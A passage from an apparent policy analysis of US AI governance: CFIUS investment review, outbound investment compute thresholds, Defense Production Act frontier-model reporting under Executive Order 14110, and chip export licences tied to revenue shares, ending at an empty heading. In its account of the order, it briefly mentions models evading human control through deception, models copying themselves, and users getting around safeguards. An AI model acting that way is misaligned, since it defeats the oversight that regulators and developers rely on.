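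The definition of critical technology comes mostly from the export control lists. It includes items that BIS controls for "regional stability", the reason BIS gave for controlling AI chips and later model weights. It also includes any "emerging and foundational" technology that the government identifies under ECRA. Since October 2020, the test for a compulsory filing has been whether the American company would need a licence to export its technology to the investor. A new export control therefore widens investment review without any change to the CFIUS rules.

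In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to more than forty countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates. Filing for the Abu Dhabi fund's stake in the chip designer would have been voluntary in the summer of 2023, unless some other control applied, but compulsory by the end of that year. The AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licence requirement, would apparently have extended compulsory filing much further. Because the CFIUS test disregards most licence exceptions, even a German or Japanese investor might have had to file.

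This link also lets BIS add to the list of compulsory CFIUS filings without first seeking public comment. Changes to the CFIUS regulations normally require public comment, but export rules do not.

### AI as a review factor and the fast track for allies

In September 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14083, the first formal presidential direction on which risks CFIUS should weigh since the committee was created in 1975. The order named AI, microelectronics, biotechnology, quantum computing and some clean energy technologies as fields that matter to American technological leadership and supply chains. It also directed the committee to consider a series of investments in one industry together, since each might look harmless alone. The order gave CFIUS no new powers, and the committee had already been reviewing chip and data deals for years, so the order's practical effect was probably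 to warn investors which deals the committee was likely to question.

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a memorandum of 21 February 2025, was meant to make investment screening easier for allies and harder for adversaries. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, it called for a "fast-track" process for investment in advanced technology from allied and partner sources. Sovereign wealth funds could use the process if they avoided partnerships with foreign adversaries. The memorandum also called for mitigation agreements to set conditions that a company could complete by a fixed date, rather than open-ended obligations.

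The Treasury announced its fast track, the Known Investor Program, in May 2025 and started a pilot that year. In February 2026 it asked for public comment and published proposed criteria for the first time. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that the criteria are based on an investor's ties to adversary countries or sanctioned parties and its record with CFIUS, and do not formally limit the programme to particular countries. In September 2026 Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, said that the programme was still a pilot and should open early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026).

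Under the programme, investors give the government detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. The government learns early who is behind a fund, and investors get quicker treatment when they later file. Such checks are needed even among allies. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes how CFIUS flagged one German pharmaceutical company's bid for another that had operations in the United States. The bidder was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

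### Cases involving data and chips

CFIUS must keep confidential what companies tell it, usually including the fact that they have filed. The public mostly learns about cases from the companies, the press or a presidential order.

One of the best-known data cases concerned Grindr, a dating app for gay men that held records of its users' locations and HIV status. Kunlun, a Chinese games company, bought it in two stages in 2016 and 2018 without notifying CFIUS. CFIUS later objected, and Kunlun agreed in 2019 to sell the app, which went to an American buyer the next year for about $600 million. CFIUS never published its reasoning, but the obvious fear was that Chinese intelligence could use such records to blackmail officials or soldiers.

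In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that the government had made Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI. Rain was a small Californian start-up designing AI chips, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was an early backer. The investor came from a friendly country and held a minority stake, so the case shows how far review had moved from its older concern with Chinese takeovers. CFIUS also examined a planned investment by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in Cerebras, a much larger designer of AI chips. The review took place while Cerebras was trying to list its shares, and CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025.

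CFIUS reports that two of the notices filed in 2025 ended in presidential prohibitions. It does not name the companies, but two published orders fit. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video-wall equipment that Suirui had bought five years earlier. In January 2026 he ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to sell a chip business it had bought from Emcore in 2024 for less than $3 million. The business made indium phosphide chips, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables. A rule that covered only deals above a minimum size would probably have missed this purchase.

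The annual figures do not show how many cases concern AI. CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI, so AI developers are counted among software publishers, computer services and research firms. The figures for chips are clearer. Notices involving makers of semiconductors and other electronic components numbered 16 in 2023, 4 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. The low count in 2024 looks like the exception, though Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) describes semiconductor activity as surging.

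Chinese investors accounted for 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country. But when CFIUS counts each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada lead, evidently because Chinese buyers withdraw and refile notices more often than others do.

### The outbound investment rules

China has plenty of capital, so the US government's concern about American investment there is only partly about money. Investors also bring business advice, introductions to customers and engineers, and a reputation that attracts other investors. President Biden's Executive Order 14105 of 9 August 2023 cited these "intangible benefits". The order declared an emergency under IEEPA, identified China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the country of concern, and covered AI, semiconductors and quantum technology.

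The Treasury then moved at the usual pace for a regulator. It asked for comments immediately and published a full draft, U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the following July. It issued the final rule in October 2024, and the restrictions took effect on 2 January 2025, almost 17 months after the order. Nvidia's first chip letter took effect on the day it arrived. The Treasury could probably have skipped the comments by claiming the foreign affairs exception. Its decision to take them anyway suggests that the secrecy and haste of the early chip controls were partly a choice.

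The programme, which lawyers often call "reverse CFIUS", requires the investor to find out what the foreign company does and then determine whether the investment is unrestricted, must be reported to the Treasury within 30 days after closing, or is illegal. An investor who fails to ask reasonable questions cannot plead ignorance. Unlike in a CFIUS review, no committee examines the deal or negotiates conditions.

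How the rule treats an investment in AI depends on what the system is for and how much computing power went into training it. The rule requires a notice if training took more than 10^23 operations and bans the investment above 10^25. The limit for the ban drops to 10^24 if the training data consist mainly of biological sequences such as DNA, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. Regardless of computing power, the rule bans investment in systems meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, and requires a notice for certain others, such as systems for cybersecurity or controlling robots.

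An American venture fund might, for example, want to pay $8 million for new shares in a private company in Shanghai. The fund is a US person, the company is Chinese, and buying the shares is a covered transaction. The rule exempts publicly traded securities, but this company is private, so the fund's obligations depend on the company's technology. If the company is training a chat model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury. If the company is training a model with 200 billion weights on the same data, the estimate is 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and the fund may not invest.

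The table shows how the result varies with the company's product and what it would be under the rule the Treasury proposed in October 2026.

| What the Shanghai company develops | Training operations | Rule in force since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service model: 1 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | No duty | Ban |
| Chat model: 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Notice | Ban |
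| Chat model: 200 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | Ban | Ban |
| Protein model: 100 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | Ban | Ban |
| Face recognition for mass surveillance | Any | Ban | Ban |

The rule's computing thresholds were soon outdated. DeepSeek's V3, released within days of the rule taking effect, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the level at which investment was banned. An American who invested in a company with an equally capable chat model would only have had to notify the Treasury.

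The programme produced about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the October 2026 proposal. That is a small number for two industries as large as chips and AI. The rule may have scared investors away, they may have already left China for other reasons, or some may have failed to report their deals. The Treasury says it has been monitoring deals that investors may have wrongly failed to report or that the rule may have prohibited.

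### From emergency order to statute

On 18 December 2025 the outbound investment programme got its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, as part of the defence authorisation act for 2026. Until then it had depended on an emergency declaration that a president could end or decline to renew. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* concludes that abolishing the programme would now effectively require congressional approval. The COINS Act is Title VIII of the Defense Production Act. That law's expiry clause covers Titles I, III and VII, so the programme should survive if Congress fails to renew them.

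Congress kept the division between banned investments and those that investors must report to the Treasury. It added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three existing fields, and let the Treasury add more after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments. It also extended the restrictions beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela for as long as Nicolás Maduro's regime lasted, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and the proposed rule leaves Venezuela out. Other provisions direct the Treasury to look for unreported deals, accept voluntary disclosures of violations and answer formal requests for guidance.

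Listing the countries in a statute has already made some difference. The Treasury proposed restrictions on investment in Russia only days after President Trump had waived sanctions on the country following a diesel deal (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). Under an emergency order, the president could have left Russia out. The executive branch still has considerable discretion, because the act takes effect only through new Treasury regulations, which the Treasury can use to amend or expand the existing restrictions (Skadden, *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026).

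The Treasury used that freedom broadly in the rule it proposed on 22 October 2026. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the draft drops the computing thresholds and bans investment in AI systems outright. It calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term, and its definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, drones, industrial robots and self-driving cars. The draft also bans investment across much of biotechnology and adds more types of chips and chipmaking equipment. Wiseman and Tang report that it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

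Law firms disagree about how much Treasury's proposed rule would change. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls the change major in its title. Wiley, in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), describes the changes to the covered technologies and countries as "modest". WilmerHale has the better case on AI, because the proposal would remove the computing threshold for a ban, which is now 10^25 operations.

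A flat ban is easier to apply than a threshold and does not go out of date, but it is much less precise. By 2026 a Chinese carmaker, clinic chain or game studio might well develop its own AI model, and the ban would cover that small model just as it covers a military targeting system. Rhodium attributes the change to the view that no single benchmark can identify advanced models when the technology changes so fast. The criticism of the old thresholds is fair, but the Treasury could instead have updated them each year or relied more on what the models are used for.

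The draft would also extend the rule's coverage of foreign companies. The present rule bars American executives at these companies from directing investments that it prohibits Americans from making. The draft would also require them to personally report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. Another change would cover companies that do their main business in a country of concern or take direction from its citizens, wherever they are registered. Rhodium attributes this change to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. After the move, the Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an investment in Manus by Benchmark, an American venture firm.

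The Treasury is taking comments on the proposal until 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rule and its thresholds remain in force until the new rule takes effect, and the proposal would not apply to earlier investments.

### What investment review can learn and impose

CFIUS sees a deal's contracts, the ownership chain behind a fund, the plans for the business and how a young AI company protects its designs, all while the companies badly want its approval. An agency writing a general rule rarely learns such detail, because it relies mainly on companies' comments and public information. In 2025 the Treasury also set up a research office of scientists and engineers to examine foreign investments.

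CFIUS can also tailor its conditions to a single company. Agreements and orders from 2025 include requirements to separate computer networks, use only authorised vendors, get approval before outsiders see certain systems, and guarantee supplies to the government for a set period. A general rule for all chip designers would be either far too heavy for most of them or too weak for the few that matter most.

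The same flexibility lets the government ask for things that are only loosely connected to security. When President Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in June 2025, after President Biden had forbidden the purchase, the government obtained a "golden share" that let it veto decisions such as closing plants or moving production abroad. The procedure would also allow similar terms for a data centre or an AI developer. Because the agreements are confidential, a company cannot easily tell whether CFIUS treats it the same as a competitor, and the public cannot judge whether the terms work.

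The main gap is in CFIUS's jurisdiction, which covers only deals with a foreign party and risks that arise from those deals. A foreign sovereign fund can put billions of dollars into an American AI developer without coming under review if it takes a small enough share and gets no board rights, technical information or say in decisions. A foreign company that builds a new American business is generally outside CFIUS's jurisdiction too, unless the site is sensitive. The America First Investment Policy sought more power over such "greenfield" investments. Chinese developers can also rent American chips, recruit engineers or train their models on an American model's answers without buying any part of a company.

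The outbound rules have a similar weakness. They bind Americans, so a Chinese company that loses an American investor can find another in Europe, the Gulf or China. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching restrictions, partly because American companies will complain that foreign rivals can still invest.

Even a complete system of investment screening would have little effect on how AI models behave. CFIUS can make a company keep a foreign shareholder away from its model weights, but it cannot make the company test whether the model would help an American customer build a biological weapon, because that danger does not come from the shareholder. A developer that raises all its money from Americans does not have to undergo CFIUS review, however dangerous its models are.

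## The Defense Production Act and frontier model reporting, 2023 to January 2025

Export controls and investment review both depend on a foreign party, such as a buyer, customer or shareholder. On 30 October 2023, President Biden applied the Defense Production Act (DPA) to American AI developers with no foreign connection. His Executive Order 14110 dealt with civil rights, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI, mostly through instructions to federal agencies. But Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require private companies to report on their most powerful models. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months, and the companies' reports were confidential.

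### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covers companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what it calls a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of weights and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards against misuse by users. This was sensible because users sometimes get around safeguards, and anyone who steals the weights can often remove the safeguards with further training.

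Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and computer security protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find a model's dangerous abilities and flaws, and describe what they had done in response.

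The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report any testing they had done related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

Section 4.2 set no standard that a model had to pass and gave officials no power to delay a release. In this first phase, it also did not require developers to test their models. Developers that tested for dangerous abilities had to report what they found, so a developer that did no such testing had little to report.

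Under a separate requirement, any company, individual or organisation that acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if it trained no models itself. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose details of their future large models.

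### The thresholds in chips and days

The order directed the Commerce Department to set technical thresholds for reporting and keep them up to date. Until it did, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, were connected (directly or through one another) by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second together.

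An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 9.89 × 10^14. A reportable cluster therefore needed:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

No training run reaches the theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent utilisation the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and would reach the threshold for a model in:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

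The table gives the same calculation for smaller clusters, again at 40 per cent.

| H100 chips | Reportable cluster? | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 80 years | 29 days |
| 25,000 | No | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 101,000 | Just | 29 days | 42 minutes |

A company with 25,000 chips could train a reportable model without owning a reportable cluster. The threshold for biological models covered much smaller developers. A university or a small drug company could afford a hundred H100s and use them to train a reportable biological model in a month.

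The order did not specify which numerical precision to use when calculating a cluster's speed. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and developers can do part of their training at 8 bits. Measured at 8 bits, about 50,500 H100s would reach the reporting threshold. Counting the manufacturer's doubled speed for calculations that skip zeros would halve that number again. The owner of a data centre with 60,000 H100s could not have told from the order alone whether it had to report.

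The wording on models was also unclear. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* observes that the interim conditions do not expressly require a model to be a dual-use foundation model. This mattered most in biology. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes about 10^23 operations, but the model has far fewer than the "tens of billions" of weights in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its developer had to report if the computing threshold was enough by itself, but not if the definition also applied. The narrower reading seems better, because the duties that the thresholds implemented all concerned dual-use foundation models.

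Few developers faced these questions at first. Almost a year after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that all or virtually all models in use fell below the lowest computing threshold for reporting. The duty was aimed at the next generation of models, so it covered plans as well as finished models.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

A president cannot impose a duty on private companies by executive order alone, so section 4.2 needed a basis in statute. The order cited the DPA as a whole. BIS later relied on section 705, which authorizes the president to obtain information from companies. President Obama had delegated that power, along with other DPA powers, to the Commerce Department in 2012.

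Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

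The president must issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS could easily meet the second condition because no agency collected such information on AI models. The requirement to define the scope was harder to reconcile with an open-ended reporting duty.

If someone ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The president can also seek an injunction against anyone who is violating the DPA, and the court must grant some form of order if the government proves the violation. Wilful refusal is a crime with a maximum sentence of one year in prison and a maximum fine of $10,000, which Congress raised from $1,000 in 1992. The fine is far less than the cost of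 a large model. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, or $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An executive would have worried more about an injunction or prison than about the fine.

The section also bars officials from publishing information that a company asks to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks such information faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report. This protection made developers more likely to answer fully, since details of security and unreleased models are valuable to competitors and thieves. But it also kept test results from outside scientists, customers and the people a dangerous model might harm. Congress could have written a law that required safety findings to be published and kept trade secrets private, as some states later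 tried to do.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Because a survey is not a regulation, BIS did not have to publish a draft under the DPA's comment requirement.

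The survey covered only companies that officials already knew about, and only at one point in time. BIS then proposed a regulation, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, that would create a continuing duty to report for everyone above the thresholds. Comments were due by 11 October, the DPA's 30-day minimum.

Under the proposal, a developer would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. Anyone acquiring or developing a large cluster, or planning to within six months, would have had to do the same. A company planning to start a large run in September, for example, would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent it questions about training, security, model weights and red-team tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer and seven days to reply to any requests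 for clarification, unless it asked for more time to clarify.

A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. The duty extended to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres.

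| | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, ignoring gains from skipped zeros |
| Network within the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
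| Location of machines | One data centre | No such condition stated |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

The revised cluster test required a faster network, which excluded some clusters, but it no longer required a single data centre, so a company could not avoid a report merely by dividing its machines between neighbouring buildings. BIS also settled whether to count skipped zeros, but not which number format to use, so it remained unclear whether the threshold was 50,500 or 101,000 H100s.

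For models, the proposal changed the threshold from the total computation used to train a model to the computation used in a "training run". BIS defined the term as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but did not make clear whether developers should add those stages together. If not, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its main training and 4 × 10^25 in later training would not have had to be reported, although its total was above 10^26.

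BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology firms, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee, which is negligible compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. There was good reason to doubt the measure. The day after BIS published its proposal, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gives better answers when it spends more computation on each question. A threshold based on training does not count that computation. But BIS needed a test that a company could apply before it knew what its model would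 be able to do, and nobody had a better one. Crossing the threshold also only triggered questions, so the developer of a harmless model would just have some paperwork to complete.

BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, so it never published the written answers to comments that the DPA requires. The 2022 chip controls took effect before the public could comment, but BIS published this rule as a proposal first. That step took up the last four-plus months of Biden's term, although BIS had already spent more than ten months drafting the proposal.

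### Was this what the act was for?

Some critics argued that Congress passed the DPA to get goods produced, whereas section 4.2 dealt with product safety. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, describes the order as driven by concern about wider "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses. On this view, the president used a defence law to enforce part of a general AI policy.

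This argument is weakest where it infers the purpose of one section from the motives behind the whole order. Companies did not have to report on jobs, and the four testing topics in the first phase all had a plausible link to security. The critics had some textual support, because the order's definition of red-teaming mentions "discriminatory outputs" and NIST could have included tests for them in its guidelines. But a possible future question about discrimination would not have made it unlawful to ask about biological weapons.

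Critics could make a better argument from the text of section 705, which lets the government collect information to administer the DPA. The act lets the president place priority orders under Title I and pay for new production under Title III, but it contains no power to ban or recall an unsafe model. If officials could not use a test result for any purpose in the act, it was hard to see why they needed it to administer the act.

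BIS tried to supply the missing purpose by pointing to the statute's broad definition of "national defense". It reasoned that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need more powerful models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could disable them. It could then decide whether to support particular kinds of development.

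Most of this is persuasive. A defence department that might depend on a model has an interest in whether it fails under attack, and the 2003 sentence on industry studies does not require officials to have a purchase in mind. The reasoning is weakest on misuse by others. BIS wanted to know whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons or could copy itself, so that the government could decide on "investments in the defense industrial base" to counteract the danger. Officials could conceivably respond by paying for vaccine factories, but a more natural response would be to stop the developer from releasing the model, which the DPA did not let them do. When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) spoke of "safeguarding against potential abuses", which sounds more like safety regulation than an industrial survey.

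#### Surveys and standing oversight

BIS and its defenders could also point to the bureau's long practice of regularly surveying industries for the armed services, NASA and other parts of government. According to the Federal Register notice, most surveys ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and some add a few industry-specific questions. BIS intended to collect the AI reports under its existing approval for such surveys.

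This precedent supports the compulsory survey of January 2024 better than it supports the proposed rule. BIS usually surveys companies as part of a study of a particular industry. The proposed rule would have required companies to answer questions every quarter for as long as they kept training large models. The questions also went well beyond production capacity to cover how a product behaved. Critics were right that the rule would have moved a power to collect information toward standing oversight.

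The critics' legal conclusion is less secure. Section 705 allows the president to require "reports and the keeping of such records", and a record-keeping duty makes sense only if it lasts for some time. The text does not limit the government to asking a company only once. The critics have a stronger case on the contents of the reports than on their frequency. BIS gave itself the right to ask for "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks and said the order mandated this, but the order contains no such item. Such an open-ended request also fits badly with the statute's condition that officials first define the scope and purpose of their inquiry.

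BIS could have fixed this and kept the rule, for example by publishing its list of questions and explaining any additions. Instead, it proposed to send each company the questions after receiving that company's notification. A developer reading the Federal Register would have known the topics and deadlines but not the questions themselves.

#### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects people, and companies, from being forced to speak. A developer might therefore have argued that the government was compelling it to describe its models and their dangers. In September 2024, a week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report publicly on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought these reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

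A developer would have had difficulty arguing that a confidential, mostly factual report to an agency was compelled speech. Businesses routinely report their income, accidents and chemical emissions to the government, and a rule that treated each form as compelled speech would make much of government impossible. The number of chips in a data centre is a fact, but a general request to describe "risks that present concerns to U.S. national security" comes closer to asking for an opinion, since engineers disagree about which risks are real. That open-ended item was again the part of the proposal most vulnerable to a challenge.

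No court had ruled on any of these arguments when the order ended. Large developers had little reason to sue over a modest reporting duty, especially while they were asking the same government for contracts, export licences and electricity.

### Foreign customers of American cloud providers

Section 4.2 was also meant to close a gap in the export controls, which did not apply when a foreign company rented chips in an American data centre. For this, President Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), relying on an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. In a notice to Congress, printed in *House Document 118-75*, Biden called such activity a continuing "unusual and extraordinary threat", the phrase that IEEPA requires.

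Under the order, the Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report their customers' training runs to the American provider, which would pass the reports on. A provider would have to cut off a reseller that refused. Resellers would also have to check customers' identities and keep records of their addresses, payment details and IP addresses.

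The Commerce Department published a draft rule on 29 January 2024. It combined these duties with identity checks by the American providers, which President Trump had ordered on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The department never finished the rule under Biden.

Even a finished rule would have missed large training runs if it had kept the order's interim test, which counted a run only if it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A Chinese company that rented 25,000 H100s in Virginia for a little over four months would have met the first condition but not the second, so the provider would not have had to report it. For runs that met both conditions, the rule would only have required providers to report who was renting the chips. Officials would have needed another power to stop the training.

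Unlike the DPA, IEEPA let the government reach anonymous foreign customers without making an argument about industrial production. But it could not be used to require reports from an American company training a model for American users. The two halves of section 4.2 therefore needed separate statutes, even though they used much the same computing thresholds.

### The end of the order and the renewal of the act

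President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation, which did not require a vote in Congress, removed the instruction on which BIS had based its proposed reporting rule, and no developer had to make the quarterly reports. Some states later passed their own reporting laws, and in 2026 the Trump administration returned to reviewing frontier models, this time by voluntary agreement.

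The revocation left section 705 and the earlier delegation of power to the Commerce Department in place. The new administration could have sent out another survey the following week, but no presidential instruction now required it to. Because the reporting duty rested on executive discretion, it could end while the statute that permitted it remained in force.

When Biden signed the order, the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Section 705 applies while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so the power to collect information would have lasted until the end of September 2027. The act lapsed in the autumn of 2025, as it had from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then revived it through short extensions, the latest to 11 December 2026.

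The latest extension was one sentence in a much larger funding package, and it only replaced one date with another. Congress attached the package to a bill about trade with Africa (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension did not change section 705, so Congress neither approved nor rejected the section's use for AI.

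The DPA was in force at the start of December 2026, and the administration was using it. On 8 October President Trump announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). On 24 November lawmakers were discussing another stopgap to fund the government after 11 December (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026). A similar package could extend the DPA beyond that date.

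The reform bill H.R. 7688, which would renew the act for longer, would also expand the definition of "national defense" and put more emphasis on public health events, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act lets officials collect the information they need to administer it, so a broader definition could give them more reasons to question AI developers, for instance about models that might help someone design a pathogen. The bill had no Senate counterpart in August 2026.

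If Congress let the act expire on 11 December 2026, section 705 would by its own wording continue until December 2028. However, the general expiry clause does not list section 705 among the provisions it exempts, as an earlier Congressional Research Service note shows. A court would probably still honour the two extra years, since the wording that grants them would otherwise have no effect. But officials can demand only the information they need to enforce or administer the act. Once the powers over priority orders and subsidies had expired, they could still investigate whether companies had obeyed past orders, but they would find it much harder to justify a new survey of frontier models.

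## Chip export licences in exchange for payments, 2025 to 2026

President Trump's revocation of the 2023 AI order did not affect the chip controls, because BIS had issued them under ECRA, which gives officials wide discretion over which licences to grant. The Biden administration had used that discretion mostly to keep advanced chips out of China. In August 2025 the Trump administration began using it to approve some sales of advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

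### The end of the Diffusion Rule

In April 2025, a month before exporters were due to comply with most of Biden's Diffusion Rule, seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw it. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, they feared that other countries would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place.

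The rule remained in the regulations because a press release cannot repeal it. According to Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must submit such rules to Congress, which can overturn them.

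The formal rescission took 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

The replacement is not obviously simpler. Citing the risk of diversion to China, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Exporters also need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that rents more than 12 million points of processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

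The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again published no draft, though it is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. As in 2022, the public learned of this from the company, which warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges. The notice covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, though the published rule used neither as a criterion.

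The administration reversed itself in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. President Trump said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something" (quoted in Dong, 2026, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*).

The government published no regulation setting out the terms. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025), a trade publication, that the licences did not explicitly make payment a condition. If a company had taken its licence and then refused to pay, the government's most obvious remedy would have been to deny its next licence.

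### The H200 and the 25 per cent charge

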